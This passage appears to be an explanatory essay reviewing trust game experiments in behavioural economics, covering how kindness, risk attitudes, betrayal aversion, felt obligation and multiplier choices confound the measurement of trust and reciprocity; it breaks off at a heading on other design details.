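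Records of past behavior give players both information about each other and an incentive to behave well. In *Sustaining Cooperation in Trust Games*, McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) removed the information and the incentive, so players had only their own experience to go on. University of Arizona students played 20 rounds of a yes-or-no trust game. The sender could end a round with 20 experimental dollars each or pass the decision to the receiver, who could split 50 evenly or take 30 and leave the sender 15. Passing therefore earned the sender more on average only if the chance of an even split was above one half.

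The computer scored every player on how often he or she had cooperated in roughly the last five opportunities. In four sessions it matched the highest-scoring senders with the highest-scoring receivers, and so on down the list. In another four it matched players at random. Nobody saw a score or knew the matching rule, so players had no reason to cooperate in order to get better partners.

| | Sorted matching | Random matching |
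|---|---|---|
| Senders who passed, rounds 1–5 | 54% | 51% |
| Senders who passed, rounds 16–20 | 53% | 27% |
| Receivers who then repaid, rounds 1–5 | 51% | 47% |
| Receivers who then repaid, rounds 16–20 | 84% | 51% |

Senders kept trusting when those who trusted were mostly matched with trustworthy receivers. Over all 20 rounds, passing earned an average of 22.29 with sorted matching and 19.49 with random matching, compared with a safe 20 for not passing. The rise in repayment to 84 percent doesn't necessarily mean that receivers became more trustworthy, because sorting matches senders who pass with receivers who repay, which would raise the figure even if no receiver changed. Senders' choices are better evidence that experience affected behaviour, since both groups started out equally trusting and trust then fell by half with random matching, where senders had worse experiences.

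### Expectations or norms?

These repeated games suggest that people trust more after learning that trust pays. In the 1995 treatment, though, senders also saw how much other senders had sent, and this may also have affected their choices.

In *Trust Can Be Learned*, Maggioni and Rossignoli (2022) studied the shortest possible history, one choice by another sender. They had 671 Italian high-school pupils play two trust games, one as sender and one as receiver, with a different partner each time. A randomly chosen half played as receivers first, so they had seen one sender's decision before choosing how much to send. These pupils sent 36 percent of their endowment on average, compared with 31 percent among pupils who were senders first, and decided about six seconds faster.

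The researchers think the pupils revised their beliefs about how trusting other people were. The effect depended on how much a pupil had received, which fits that account. But a pupil who has just received a generous transfer may also want to pass the kindness on, and one who has already played a round understands the game better. The effect is modest, at five percentage points.

Separating expectations from norms requires asking players what they expect. Baumgartner, Galeotti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust as a Social Norm?* with about 155 refugees from Turkey and 83 from Afghanistan living in Switzerland. Each refugee had five Swiss francs and could pass any whole number of them to an anonymous person in France, Germany or Switzerland. They also guessed how much that person would return, and earned a bonus of 1.50 francs if they were right.

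About a third of each group played without a history. Another third first saw how much ten earlier players from their own country and ten Swiss players had sent. The rest saw the same information and learned that their own choice would be published anonymously to all participants from their country. In the charts they saw, the most common choice was 5 francs among Swiss players, 3 among Turkish refugees and 2 among Afghans.

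| Average sent, in francs | No history | Shown others' choices | Shown others' choices, own choice published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish refugees | 3.25 | 4.04 | 3.73 |
| Afghan refugees | 2.21 | 2.78 | 3.18 |

Turkish refugees sent significantly more after seeing the charts. Among Afghan refugees, the average rose significantly only when their choices would also be published, although nobody in the Afghan group that saw the charts without publication kept all five francs. The researchers had predicted that publication would move people back towards their compatriots' habits, but this did not happen in the Afghan group. They suggest that Turkish refugees may have felt watched by their compatriots, while Afghans may have wanted to show that fitting in was wise. Neither explanation has much support, because publication made no significant difference to the average in either group once players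 had seen the charts.

Refugees who saw the charts sent more than those who had not, but they did not expect significantly larger shares back, and Turkish refugees who saw them expected slightly smaller shares. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the refugees were following what they took to be a Swiss norm of trusting people. This conflicts with an earlier study by Bicchieri, Xiao and Muldoon, who found that people did not punish mistrust and concluded that trusting is not a norm.

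The case for a norm is plausible but incomplete. The comparison leaves out people who sent nothing, whose expectations may have been the lowest. With only about 50 Turkish and 28 Afghan refugees in each condition, it could also have missed moderate changes in expectations. The refugees hardly needed to become more optimistic to send more, because even without charts they expected about half of the tripled money back, well above the third they needed to break even. The charts might have reassured hesitant players that sending a lot was sensible, rather than making them feel that they ought to.

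It is also unclear whether the refugees were following the Swiss in particular. Everyone who saw a chart saw figures for both nationalities, so the refugees may have followed the higher number, whichever group it came from. The charts, which the researchers based on their first participants, also did not match the final results. The full sample of 200 Swiss players sent 2.79 francs on average, less than the Turkish refugees had sent before seeing a chart.

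## How much of the money is kindness rather than trust or reciprocity?

The 1995 experiment could not distinguish senders who expected repayment from those who simply liked giving. It also could not distinguish receivers who were repaying trust from those who wanted equal shares. A receiver who wants equal shares returns twice what the sender sent, so senders who send more get more back. The link that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe found between the amounts sent and returned could therefore come from a preference for equal shares, without any reciprocity.

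The economist James Cox compared the trust game with two dictator games to separate kindness from trust and reciprocity (*How to identify trust and reciprocity*, 2004). Different students from the University of Arizona played each game.

### Cox's three games

- **Trust game.** 32 pairs played the usual game, with $10 each and a multiplier of three.
- **Sender-only game.** 30 senders could pass any part of their $10, and the experimenter tripled it as before. The receivers also had $10 but could not return anything.
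- **Receiver-only game.** 32 pairs started with the amounts that the trust game's players had held after the sender's move. The richer person could then give money to the poorer one.

EconPort's *Dictator Controls for Investment Game* explains that Cox told players in the receiver-only game how the two starting amounts were related. He did not tell them that the amounts came from other people's decisions. Knowing this might have made them feel grateful to somebody.

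Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, list the averages:

| | Trust game | Sender-only game | Receiver-only game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sent | $5.97 | $3.63 | no decision |
| Average returned | $4.94 | no decision | $2.06 |

(They print $3.36 for the sender-only game, but 30 whole-dollar amounts cannot average $3.36. A total of $100 gives $3.33 and $101 gives $3.37. The digits must have changed places, since $3.63 fits a total of $109 and also the 61 percent that other researchers calculate from Cox's data.)

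Cox's measure of trust is the first row's difference, and his measure of reciprocity is the second row's:

- trust: 5.97 − 3.63 = $2.34, or 39 percent of the money sent
- reciprocity: 4.94 − 2.06 = $2.88, or 58 percent of the money returned

By this calculation, kindness accounts for about three fifths of what senders passed, and kindness or a preference for equality accounts for about two fifths of what receivers returned. Both differences were statistically significant but very imprecise. The spreads that Mayo and colleagues list imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly $0.40 to $4.30 for trust and $0.20 to $5.60 for reciprocity.

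People were also more likely to give something in the trust game than in the comparison games. According to EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, a summary of the study, 26 of 32 senders passed money in the trust game, and 19 of 30 did when none could come back. Of the 26 receivers in each game who had extra money to give, 18 returned some in the trust game and 13 did in the receiver-only game.

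Kindness also helps explain why people send money even when they lose by it. Senders in Cox's trust game ended up about a dollar worse off on average. Similar people gave away $3.63 with no prospect of a return, so losing a dollar may not bother senders much.

### Why the comparison can reveal trust

Cox defines trust more narrowly than usual. In *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox 2000), an earlier version of the study, a sender shows trust only by risking an outcome that he or she likes less than another available outcome, and losing money is not enough to meet this definition.

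A sender who would give $4 in the sender-only game would keep $6 and leave the receiver with $22. If the same person passes $4 in the trust game, the worst result is that the receiver returns nothing, which leaves the same $6 and $22. The sender would have chosen that result anyway, so passing $4 requires no trust.

Now suppose this sender passes $8 in the trust game. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender ends up with $2 and the receiver with $34. The sender likes this less than $6 and $22, the split they chose in the sender-only game when both were available. The sender must therefore hope that the receiver will return enough to make the risk worthwhile.

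The argument for reciprocity works the same way. If a receiver would give $3 in the receiver-only game but returns $7 in the trust game, with the same amounts available, a taste for kindness or equality doesn't explain the extra $4.

In the formal version, the gap has to exceed one dollar, since a person limited to whole dollars might like $4 and $5 equally well. Cox drops this one-dollar margin when he tests averages. The argument also assumes that people have one favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it.

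### What different people's choices can show

The argument is about one person's choices in two games, but each of Cox's students played only one. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large enough difference between their averages is evidence that the chance of repayment matters to some senders, but it does not show how many. The $2.34 difference would arise if every sender passed $2.34 more when repayment was possible, or if about a quarter of them passed $10 more and the rest did not change.

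Averages from small groups also vary a great deal. In Cox's earlier run, 30 trust game senders passed $6.00 on average and 38 sender-only players passed $5.81. The 19-cent difference was far from significant, and Cox concluded that the experiment gave no evidence of trust. Receivers returned an average of $7.17 in the trust game and $5.10 in the receiver-only game, which was some evidence of reciprocity.

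Even the direction of that 19-cent difference depended on which players Cox counted. He excluded three sender-only players whose questionnaires suggested they had misunderstood the task, and a fourth who had taken part before. With all four included, the sender-only average rises to $6.14, which is more than the average in the trust game.

Kindness accounts for 97 percent of the money sent in one run and 61 percent in the other. The two results conflict less than those percentages suggest, because a true difference of about $1 between the games would be within both runs' margins of error.

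Brülhart and Usunier (2008), in *Verified Trust*, doubt that larger groups would solve the problem. People offered a chance to give may think about how much to give without considering whether to give at all. That would inflate transfers in both games, but perhaps not equally. Senders in the trust game may also pass money because they are curious about what the receiver will do, a motive that is absent from a sender-only game because the receiver makes no decision.

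Ashraf et al. had students in three countries play both the trust game and the dictator game. Using the same people in both removes chance differences between groups, but people may still understand the two games differently. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked participants how they perceived the games and found that perceptions of the same game differed widely. They also depended on the order in which participants played the games.

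Brülhart and Usunier describe a design by Buchan, Croson and Dawes that keeps both stages of the trust game. Receivers decide how much to return, but the money goes to a randomly chosen sender instead of the one who passed it, so senders cannot profit from their own receiver's honesty. Senders passed 61 percent as much as in the ordinary trust game, the same proportion as in Cox's 2004 study. This makes it less likely that Cox's result came only from his leaving out the second stage.

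### Motives that do not add up

Dividing $5.97 into $3.63 of kindness and $2.34 of trust also assumes, as Ashraf et al. point out, that the motives add up, so that trust is whatever remains after subtracting kindness. This assumption can fail in at least two ways.

One problem with the subtraction is the upper limit on transfers. Suppose a sender would give away $4 out of kindness and also expects receivers to return half of what they get. Passing all $10 then looks like a good investment, with an expected return of $15. Subtracting the $4 leaves only $6 attributed to trust, although a selfish person with the same expectations would also have passed $10. In Cox's trust game, 13 of the 32 senders passed everything, so the limit could matter a good deal.

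The other problem is that kindness costs the sender less when the sender trusts the receiver to return money. Suppose a sender expects exactly one third back, the break-even share. A selfish sender gains nothing by passing money. A slightly kind one might pass all $10, expecting to end up with $10 as before while the receiver ends up with $30. In the sender-only game, the same person has to pay for every gift and might give only $2. Subtracting that $2 from the $10 attributes $8 to trust, but without kindness this sender would have had no reason to pass anything. The $10 can't be divided between the two motives, because the sender needed both to pass the full amount.

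The difference between the games is still evidence that expectations about the receiver matter. It just isn't a reliable measure of how many dollars they account for. (It may also reflect how people feel about taking risks, which the sender-only game removes along with the chance of repayment.)

### Trust replicates better than reciprocity

Mayo and colleagues, among them one of the three original experimenters, repeated Cox's study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used the same numbers of pairs but gave players $1 instead of $10. The shares below divide total amounts:

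| | Cox, students | Mayo and colleagues, online |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent, trust game | 60% | 62% |
| Share sent, sender-only game | 36% | 36% |
| Share returned, trust game | 28% | 34% |
| Share returned, receiver-only game | 12% | 29% |

The senders' results were almost identical to Cox's, despite the smaller stakes and the different people. Online receivers returned more to trusting senders than Cox's students had, but they were nearly as generous to people who had not sent them anything, so the evidence for reciprocity disappeared.

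About half the workers who started the online experiment left before the end, but dropouts from the receiver-only game left at much the same points as dropouts from the sender-only game. Poor understanding of the instructions did not explain the result either. When the researchers also allowed for how long players had waited and how quickly they decided, they found weak signs of reciprocity, significant only at the 10 percent level.

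Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, a replication that borrows Cox's title, found the same pattern with Americans recruited through the website Prolific. Senders passed less when receivers could not return money. Receivers who got money automatically did not give back significantly less than those whose sender had chosen to pass it. (They call theirs the first replication outside a university, but Mayo and colleagues had already made one.)

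Online workers may feel more strongly about equal pay, or they may feel sorry for somebody who started with less through bad luck. The second possibility would be a problem for Cox's method, because a trust game sender with $0 has chosen to give up $10, while the poorer person in the receiver-only game never had it. If bad luck attracts extra sympathy, the receiver-only game overstates how much a trust game receiver would have returned without reciprocity.

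The difference in stakes is a less obvious explanation. Cox and Deck applied the same three-part method to a yes-or-no trust game and found that anonymity affected whether reciprocity appeared, but doubling the payments did not. Cutting the payments to a tenth could have a different effect.

Brülhart and Usunier cite other laboratory evidence for reciprocity. In a yes-or-no experiment by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, 65 percent of receivers repaid a sender who had chosen to trust them, and 33 percent gave the same amount when the sender had had no choice. But Brülhart and Usunier also cite Dufwenberg and Gneezy, who found no significant difference between returns in a similar game and gifts in a dictator game.

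Averaging over all receivers may hide some reciprocity, because they face different amounts of inequality. A transfer of $2 leaves the players with $8 and $16, and a transfer of $10 leaves them with $0 and $40. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, collected planned responses to different possible transfers to compare choices at the same starting inequality. With inequality taken into account, Cox's three games provided evidence of reciprocity.

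### Rich and poor receivers

Brülhart and Usunier tested for kindness within the trust game itself, rather than by comparing two kinds of game. They varied how much money the receiver had at the start. A kind sender should give more to a poor receiver, who needs the money more. A sender looking for repayment has no reason to prefer the poor receiver and may prefer the rich one, who can afford to return more.

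In one experiment, 119 first-year students at the University of Lausanne played as senders, with 10 Swiss francs for each receiver they faced. Receivers started with nothing, 10 francs or 20 francs, and senders knew which. Fifty of the senders faced two receivers at once, one with nothing and one with 20 francs, so the researchers could compare how the same person treated richer and poorer receivers. Two sessions used coins and envelopes, and two took place over the internet. Unlike in the 1995 experiment, receivers could return their own starting money as well as the tripled transfer.

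In *Does the trust game measure trust?*, the shorter published account, Brülhart and Usunier (2012) report that senders passed 7.04 francs on average and did not favour poor receivers. Senders passed 0.01 francs more for each extra franc that a receiver started with, which comes to 0.20 francs more for a receiver who started with 20 francs than for one who started with none. This difference is far from significant, and senders motivated by kindness would have given more to the poorer receiver. Among the 50 senders who faced both a rich and a poor receiver, the difference was about 0.06 francs. The researchers conclude that kindness is not the dominant reason for sending money.

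They are right that a strong preference for the poor would have shown up, but a weak one might not have. Given the standard error for the 50 senders, the data are consistent with a transfer to the poor receiver about 0.7 francs larger than to the rich one, a tenth of the average.

Brülhart and Usunier discuss a more basic difficulty in their 2008 version. A sender may want to help the poor receiver but also expect the rich one to repay more. These motives have opposite effects on transfers and can cancel out, so a sender who is both kind and calculating may send both receivers the same amount.

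Brülhart and Usunier asked senders how much they expected back. Stated expectations at first had almost no relation to transfers. The relation became significant after they dropped five answers in which senders expected more than three times what they had passed. A sender who expected a 50 percent profit passed about 0.46 francs more than one who expected to break even. Dropping five of 169 answers should not change the result this much, and the dropped answers were odd but possible, since receivers could add their own money. Brülhart and Usunier argue that people report expectations inaccurately, which would make the relation look weaker than it is.

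The senders who faced two receivers passed slightly more to the poor one when expectations were held constant, though the result was only borderline significant. The effect of expectations was about twice as large. Brülhart and Usunier therefore consider kindness a secondary motive. Their calculations left more than three quarters of the variation in transfers unexplained, even when comparing the same person's two choices.

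### Why the two tests disagree

Cox found that kindness could account for most of the money sent, while Brülhart and Usunier, who measured a different kind of kindness, found that it played at most a small part.

Brülhart and Usunier define kindness as concern for how much money the other person ends up with, and assume that this concern is greater when the other person is poor. They exclude "warm glow", the pleasure of giving regardless of who benefits or by how much. People who give for the warm glow treat rich and poor receivers alike, as do people who pass money because the experimenter will triple it and they like to see the total grow. Neither motive counts as kindness in their test, though both do in Cox's sender-only game.

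The amounts suggest that these other motives are important. Cox's sender-only players and their receivers each started with $10, so anyone who wanted equality should have given nothing. The senders gave $3.63 on average, which left them with $6.37 and the receiver with nearly $21. Sympathy for somebody poorer cannot explain these gifts, so a test based on the receiver's poverty could easily miss the motive behind them.

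A preference for equality does not explain the Lausanne transfers either. A sender with 10 francs who wants equality should pass 2.50 francs to a receiver with nothing, which leaves each with 7.50, and should pass nothing to a receiver who already has 10 or 20 francs. Transfers averaged about 7 francs to both rich and poor receivers.

Vernon Smith's evidence against kindness has a similar limit. Brülhart and Usunier describe a game of his in which the first player could end it immediately on terms that strongly favoured the second. None of the 26 first players did. This rules out extreme generosity in most people, but someone who dislikes inequality would also have refused, and someone mildly generous might have been unwilling to give up that much money.

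### Is the share sent a measure of trust?

Researchers are often uneasy about calling the first player's behaviour trust. *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, a 2012 working paper, calls the first player a "trustor" but concedes that the term is "common, although questionable", because the motive may be altruism. In *Trust and Reciprocity*, a survey of such experiments, Charness and Shmidov (2014) say that people often mistake behaviour with other motives for trust.

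If Brülhart and Usunier are right, the label "trust" is reasonable, since expected repayment is the main systematic reason for sending money. Cox's approach supports the weaker claim that the share sent reflects trust mixed with a good deal of giving that would happen anyway. This claim has better evidence. Two online replications found that people send less when nothing can be returned, but in both Cox's 2004 study and the first replication, people in that situation still sent more than a third of their money.

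The receiver's behavior is easier to interpret than the sender's, as long as researchers call the share returned trustworthiness. Calling it reciprocity is harder to justify because the evidence from receiver-only games is mixed.

The mixture of kindness and trust in what senders pass matters most when researchers compare groups. Suppose people in one group pass 60 percent of their money in the trust game and 36 percent in the sender-only game, and people in another pass 50 percent and 26 percent. By Cox's subtraction, trust adds 24 percentage points in both groups, and the groups differ only in kindness. Researchers who ran the trust game alone would report that the first group was more trusting.

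## Is sending money only a willingness to take risks?

Differences in kindness or caution can make one group look more trusting than another. A sender who passes money swaps a certain amount for an uncertain one, as a gambler does. Two senders may have the same opinion of strangers but send different amounts because one dislikes risk more.

Suppose every sender believes that 80 percent of receivers will return half of the tripled money and the rest will return nothing. A sender who passes M then ends up with 10 + 0.5M four times in five and 10 − M otherwise. Someone indifferent to risk passes all $10 and expects to end up with $12 on average. Economists describe caution by assuming that an extra dollar matters less to a person who already has more. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of money, the sender chooses M to maximise

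0.8 ln(10 + 0.5M) + 0.2 ln(10 − M),

which gives M = $4. A milder form of caution, in which satisfaction grows with the square root of money, gives $6.67.

A country of risk-neutral people would therefore send 100 percent and a country of people with logarithmic utility 40 percent, though both expect the same from receivers. A researcher who measured trust by the share sent would call the second country far less trusting, when its people are only more cautious. Economists call this the risk-trust confound.

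### Replacing the receiver with a computer

Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, compared senders who faced a person with senders who faced a computer. They had 204 students at the University of Mannheim play as senders, each in one of four versions:

- A person decided how much to return, and senders had no information about earlier games.
- A person decided, and senders first saw how receivers had behaved in the 1995 experiment.
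- A computer drew the repayment from the 1995 results, which senders saw, and there was no second person.
- A computer drew the repayment in the same way, but a second person, who made no decision, received whatever the computer did not return.

The last version keeps any wish to benefit another person but removes the need to trust that person.

All the students also made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, a standard test designed by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. The safer lottery paid €2.00 or €1.60, and the riskier one paid €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of the higher prize was 10 percent in the first choice and rose by 10 percentage points with each choice. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth choice, and a risk-averse person switches later. Houser and colleagues classed students who switched by the fourth choice as risk-seeking,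 those who switched at the fifth or sixth as risk-neutral, and those who switched later as risk-averse.

If sending money to a person is just a gamble, these types should differ in both kinds of game. The table adds up the researchers' counts of senders who passed at least 4 of their 10 units:

| | Person decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 23 of 38 (61%) | 20 of 33 (61%) |
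| Risk-neutral | 25 of 35 (71%) | 33 of 49 (67%) |
| Risk-seeking | 16 of 23 (70%) | 24 of 26 (92%) |

Houser and colleagues found that risk-seeking students were much more likely to send a large amount to a computer, a statistically significant difference, but found no significant relation between risk attitudes and the amount sent to a person. They conclude that trusting is not closely tied to risk attitudes, which supports treating the share sent as a measure of trust.

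The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. Risk-seeking students were 9 percentage points more likely than risk-averse ones to pass a large amount to a person, but the sample was so small that the margin of error is about 24 points. The true difference could be zero or as large as the 32 points in the computer games. The lottery test also did not predict behaviour well in general. Houser and colleagues found no simple correlation between risk attitudes and transfers, even with a computer, and the relation appeared only after they sorted students into types. They acknowledge that risk attitudes may still affect trust in some more complicated way.

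### The opposite result in Cape Town

Chetty, Hofmeyr, Kincaid and Monroe argue in *The Trust Game Does Not (Only) Measure Trust* (2021) that people who tolerate more risk do send more, so risk attitudes confound the game's measure of trust. *An Experimental Analysis of the Risk-Trust Confound* (2017), Chetty's master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, had set out the method and early results. It repeats the four Mannheim versions with 202 students, 118 of whom were senders with 100 rand each.

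The main difference is how the researchers measured risk attitudes. Chetty gave students 40 choices between lotteries with prizes from 0 to 280 rand, instead of ten choices with small prizes. She estimated a number r, assuming the satisfaction from y rand is y to the power r. A risk-neutral person has an r of 1, and a lower r means more caution. The method allows for mistakes in individual choices and does not require sorting people into types. The average estimate was 0.05, so the typical student was about as cautious as the logarithmic sender above.

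Students who sent more had a higher r. When a person decided the repayment, r was about 0.24 higher for someone who sent everything than for someone who sent nothing. When a computer decided, the difference was 0.13. Both results were statistically significant. In Mannheim, risk attitudes had predicted only the choices involving a computer.

More lottery choices should measure caution better, but the precision of the thesis's estimates is hard to believe. The standard error was 0.05 when Chetty estimated one average r from all 202 students, but 0.02 when he related r to the amounts sent by only 116 students and had several other factors to estimate as well. When he also allowed for people giving too much or too little weight to probabilities, the second standard error rose to 0.14 and the relation between r and the amount sent was no longer significant. Some sign of a confound remained, because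 students who sent more to a person seemed to give more weight to the better prizes in the lotteries.

The average transfers show little difference between people and computers at either university:

| Average share sent | Mannheim | Cape Town |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides, no information | 44% | 36% |
| Person decides, 1995 results shown | 55% | 34% |
| Computer decides, no second person | 52% | 35% |
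| Computer decides, second person benefits | 50% | 30% |

Chetty reports that the last two Cape Town figures differ significantly and suggests that senders reacted to the second person's presence. However, the thesis's p-values for these comparisons can be reproduced only by counting each sender 40 times, once for every lottery choice. If each sender is counted once, the difference could easily be due to chance.

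Earlier studies do not settle the disagreement. Eckel and Wilson (2004), in *Is trust a risky decision?*, used a yes-or-no trust game and found no relation between trusting and choices in two gambling tasks, one of which imitated the returns in a trust game. But Chetty points out that 38 percent of their participants did not believe they had a real partner. Ashraf et al. also found no relation when they measured risk attitudes with six choices between a gamble and a certain amount. Chetty describes an experiment by Schechter in rural Paraguay in which villagers who bet more on the roll of a die did send more in the trust game. They always bet first, though, which may have led them to think of the trust game as another bet.

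Lotteries may also measure the wrong kind of caution. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg note that a lottery's odds are stated, whereas a sender does not know the chance of repayment. Someone may accept known odds and still avoid unknown ones. The Mannheim results fit this idea, since 11 of 48 senders with no information passed nothing to a person, compared with 3 of 48 who had seen the 1995 results. In *Trust and risk revisited*, Fairley, Sanfey and colleagues add that trusting means giving another person control. They propose measuring risk attitudes in a "risky trust game" that keeps the setting of the ordinary one.

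### The extra cost of betrayal

People may also mind losing money more when somebody cheated them than when they were unlucky. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, call this added harm a betrayal cost, and the reluctance to risk it is known as betrayal aversion. This reluctance would make people send less to a person than they would risk on a lottery with the same odds.

Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser recruited students in the Boston area and offered the first player in each pair a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8. In the trust version, a second player chose whether to share, so that each got $15, or take $22 and leave the first player $8. In another version, a draw from an urn of marbles decided between the same two outcomes, and the second player only received the money. A third group made the same choice with the urn but no second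 player.

First players did not know the odds. Each stated the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would gamble. If the actual chance was at least that high, the gamble went ahead, and otherwise the player got $10. Players had no reason to exaggerate. Someone who would accept a 40 percent chance but says 60 percent misses a gamble worth taking if the actual chance is 50 percent. The actual chance was about 29 percent in every version, because 9 of the 31 second players in the trust version chose to share and the experimenters filled the urn to match.

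A player who cares only about expected earnings accepts when

15p + 8(1 − p) = 10,

or at any higher chance, which gives a minimum p of 2/7, or about 0.29. Now suppose that being cheated feels as bad as losing another $3. The bad outcome is then worth only $5 when a person causes it, and the condition becomes

15p + 5(1 − p) = 10,

so p has to be at least 0.50. This player would accept a 40 percent chance from the urn and refuse a 40 percent chance from a person, even though the gamble pays $10.80 on average in both cases.

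| Lowest acceptable chance of $15 | Urn, no second player | Urn, second player benefits | Person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Number of first players | 25 | 29 | 31 |

The medians almost exactly match the example's prediction for a betrayal cost of $3. The difference between the urn and the person was highly significant, and it appeared among both men and women and both white and minority students. A dislike of risk cannot explain the difference, because the amounts of money were the same. Concern for the second player's earnings cannot explain it either, because those were also the same in the last two columns.

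However, Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that dislikes other than a dislike of betrayal could have the same effect. People may hate giving up control, or feel uncomfortable about putting another person in a position to cheat. Bohnet and Zeckhauser prefer betrayal as the explanation because employers in similar experiments pay to punish workers who exploit their trust, and a dislike of losing control would not explain that punishment.

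The unusual question may also have contributed. In theory, a player's answer does not depend on how many second players he or she expects to share. But a student asked how many trustworthy people there would have to be might partly answer how many there ought to be, which is unlikely to happen when the question is about an urn. The averages from Mannheim and Cape Town show no sign of betrayal aversion. Senders who had seen the 1995 results passed slightly more to a person than to a computer acting for a second person, though the differences were too small to mean much.

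In 2008, Bohnet, Greig, Herrmann and Zeckhauser extended the comparison to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. They found that people generally demanded better odds when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on chance, so the earlier result was not limited to students in Boston.

If being cheated feels worse in some countries than in others, comparing trust between them is also harder. Suppose that in two countries everybody expects 45 percent of second players to share, and nobody minds ordinary risk. In the first, being cheated feels like losing another $1, so people require at least a 37.5 percent chance that the second player will share, and they send the money. In the second, it feels like losing another $3, so they require 50 percent and keep the money. People in both countries would respond alike to a test of attitudes to lotteries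 and to a question about how many people are trustworthy. Whether the second country is "less trusting" depends on whether trust means a belief about other people or a willingness to rely on them.

### Sending money because one ought to

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, have the opposite puzzle to explain, since they find that people trust more than their own beliefs and caution would justify. In their usual game, a sender either keeps $5 or passes it to a partner, who gets $20 and then returns $10 or nothing. They asked senders to estimate the chance of repayment and to state the lowest chance of winning at which they would bet $5 to get $10 in a lottery. Their first two studies gave these results:

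| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of repayment | 45% | 59% |
| Average lowest acceptable chance in a lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Senders whose estimate met their own lottery threshold | 30% | 30% |
| Senders who passed the money | 64% | 56% |
| Receivers willing to repay | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many people passed the money as would be expected to if they had treated it as a bet. Inaccurate answers could explain some of this gap, especially if people say they need better odds than they would really accept. But Dunning and colleagues think many senders feel obliged to trust, because keeping the money would insult the partner by implying that he or she is dishonest.

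Senders' reported feelings support this. Those who expected to feel more guilty or tense about keeping the money than about passing it were more likely to pass it. This difference in feelings explained 13 percent of the variation in choices across several studies, compared with 9 percent for expected repayment and 0.3 percent for risk tolerance. Among people who passed the money, 41 percent said they did not want to or had mixed feelings, while 18 percent had similar doubts about whether they should. However, people who have decided to pass the money may justify their choice by reporting guilt about keeping it. Most of the variation in choices also remains unexplained.

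Senders do not seem to be trying to look good, since making the decision completely private did not reduce trust. If they send money out of obligation, they must feel that obligation even when nobody is watching.

Changing who decides the repayment is a better test than asking about feelings. In one experiment, some receivers had to flip a coin instead of choosing whether to repay. The coin slightly improved the sender's odds, so a sender who cared only about expected return should have been at least as willing to pass the money. A sender afraid of betrayal should have been more willing, because losing a coin flip is not a betrayal. Instead, the proportion who passed the money fell from 67 to 44 percent. Senders also thought it less rude to keep the $5 when a coin would decide, which fits the idea that refusing a person is an insult. Brülhart and Usunier suggest another motive, curiosity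 about what the receiver will do, which could also have contributed to the fall.

Dunning and colleagues also compared the trust game with a version in which both players choose at the same time, modelled on the prisoner's dilemma. The possible payments were the same, but in two studies 31 and 36 percent of students took the risk of cooperating, compared with 63 and 56 percent in the trust game. Students expected somewhat less cooperation from their partners in the simultaneous version, but this explained only part of the difference. The games are not quite equivalent, though, because a partner who chooses at the same time cannot respond to being trusted.

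The coin experiment seems to contradict Bohnet and Zeckhauser, whose players demanded better odds from a person than from an urn. The difference may be because their players stated a threshold for a whole group of second players, which doesn't insult any particular person. In Dunning and colleagues' game, keeping the money means refusing one specific partner. People expect to feel betrayed if that partner keeps everything, but Dunning and colleagues found that how strongly they expected to feel this way was unrelated to whether they passed the money.

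Expected repayment still matters, since Dunning and colleagues report that people trust more after learning that receivers are more trustworthy than they had thought. Obligation may also have less influence in the original trust game than in these all-or-nothing versions. In the original game, a sender can show some confidence without risking much by passing, for example, $3 of the $10.

Another way to separate the two motives would be to let senders avoid the decision. Dunning and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people dressed as Santa Claus asked for donations outside a Boston store. Donations rose by 70 percent, but 30 percent more customers left by a side door where nobody was asking. Senders in a trust game could similarly be allowed to leave with their $5 before the partner hears about the game. Those who pass money only because refusing feels wrong should then leave, while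 those who expect to profit would have no reason to.

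## What must be held constant before countries can be compared?

Differences in caution, generosity or dislike of being cheated can make one country's senders look more trusting than another's. Differences in how the experiment is run can do the same, because they may change how players behave. Researchers who take the trust game to a new country rarely copy the 1995 version exactly. To save money or time, they may double transfers instead of tripling them, pay only a few of the players, or have everyone play both roles.

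### A national gap made by the multiplier

In two hypothetical countries, Northland and Southland, people have identical beliefs about strangers. In each, a quarter of senders expect to get back 30 percent of the multiplied money, half expect 40 percent and a quarter expect 60 percent. All senders are selfish and indifferent to risk, so they send everything if they expect a profit and nothing if they expect a loss.

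If researchers triple the money sent in Northland but double it in Southland, senders must get back more than a third of the multiplied amount to profit in Northland, and more than half in Southland.

| | Expect 30% (a quarter) | Expect 40% (half) | Expect 60% (a quarter) | Average share sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland, tripled | send nothing | send everything | send everything | 75% |
| Southland, doubled | send nothing | send nothing | send everything | 25% |

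Northland appears three times as trusting, although its people think exactly as Southlanders do.

Receivers can produce a false gap in the other direction. If every receiver in both countries returned exactly what the sender passed, as several did in Irvine, they would return 33 percent of the tripled money but 50 percent of the doubled money. Southland's receivers would then look more trustworthy even though both groups followed the same rule.

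### Other details that can differ

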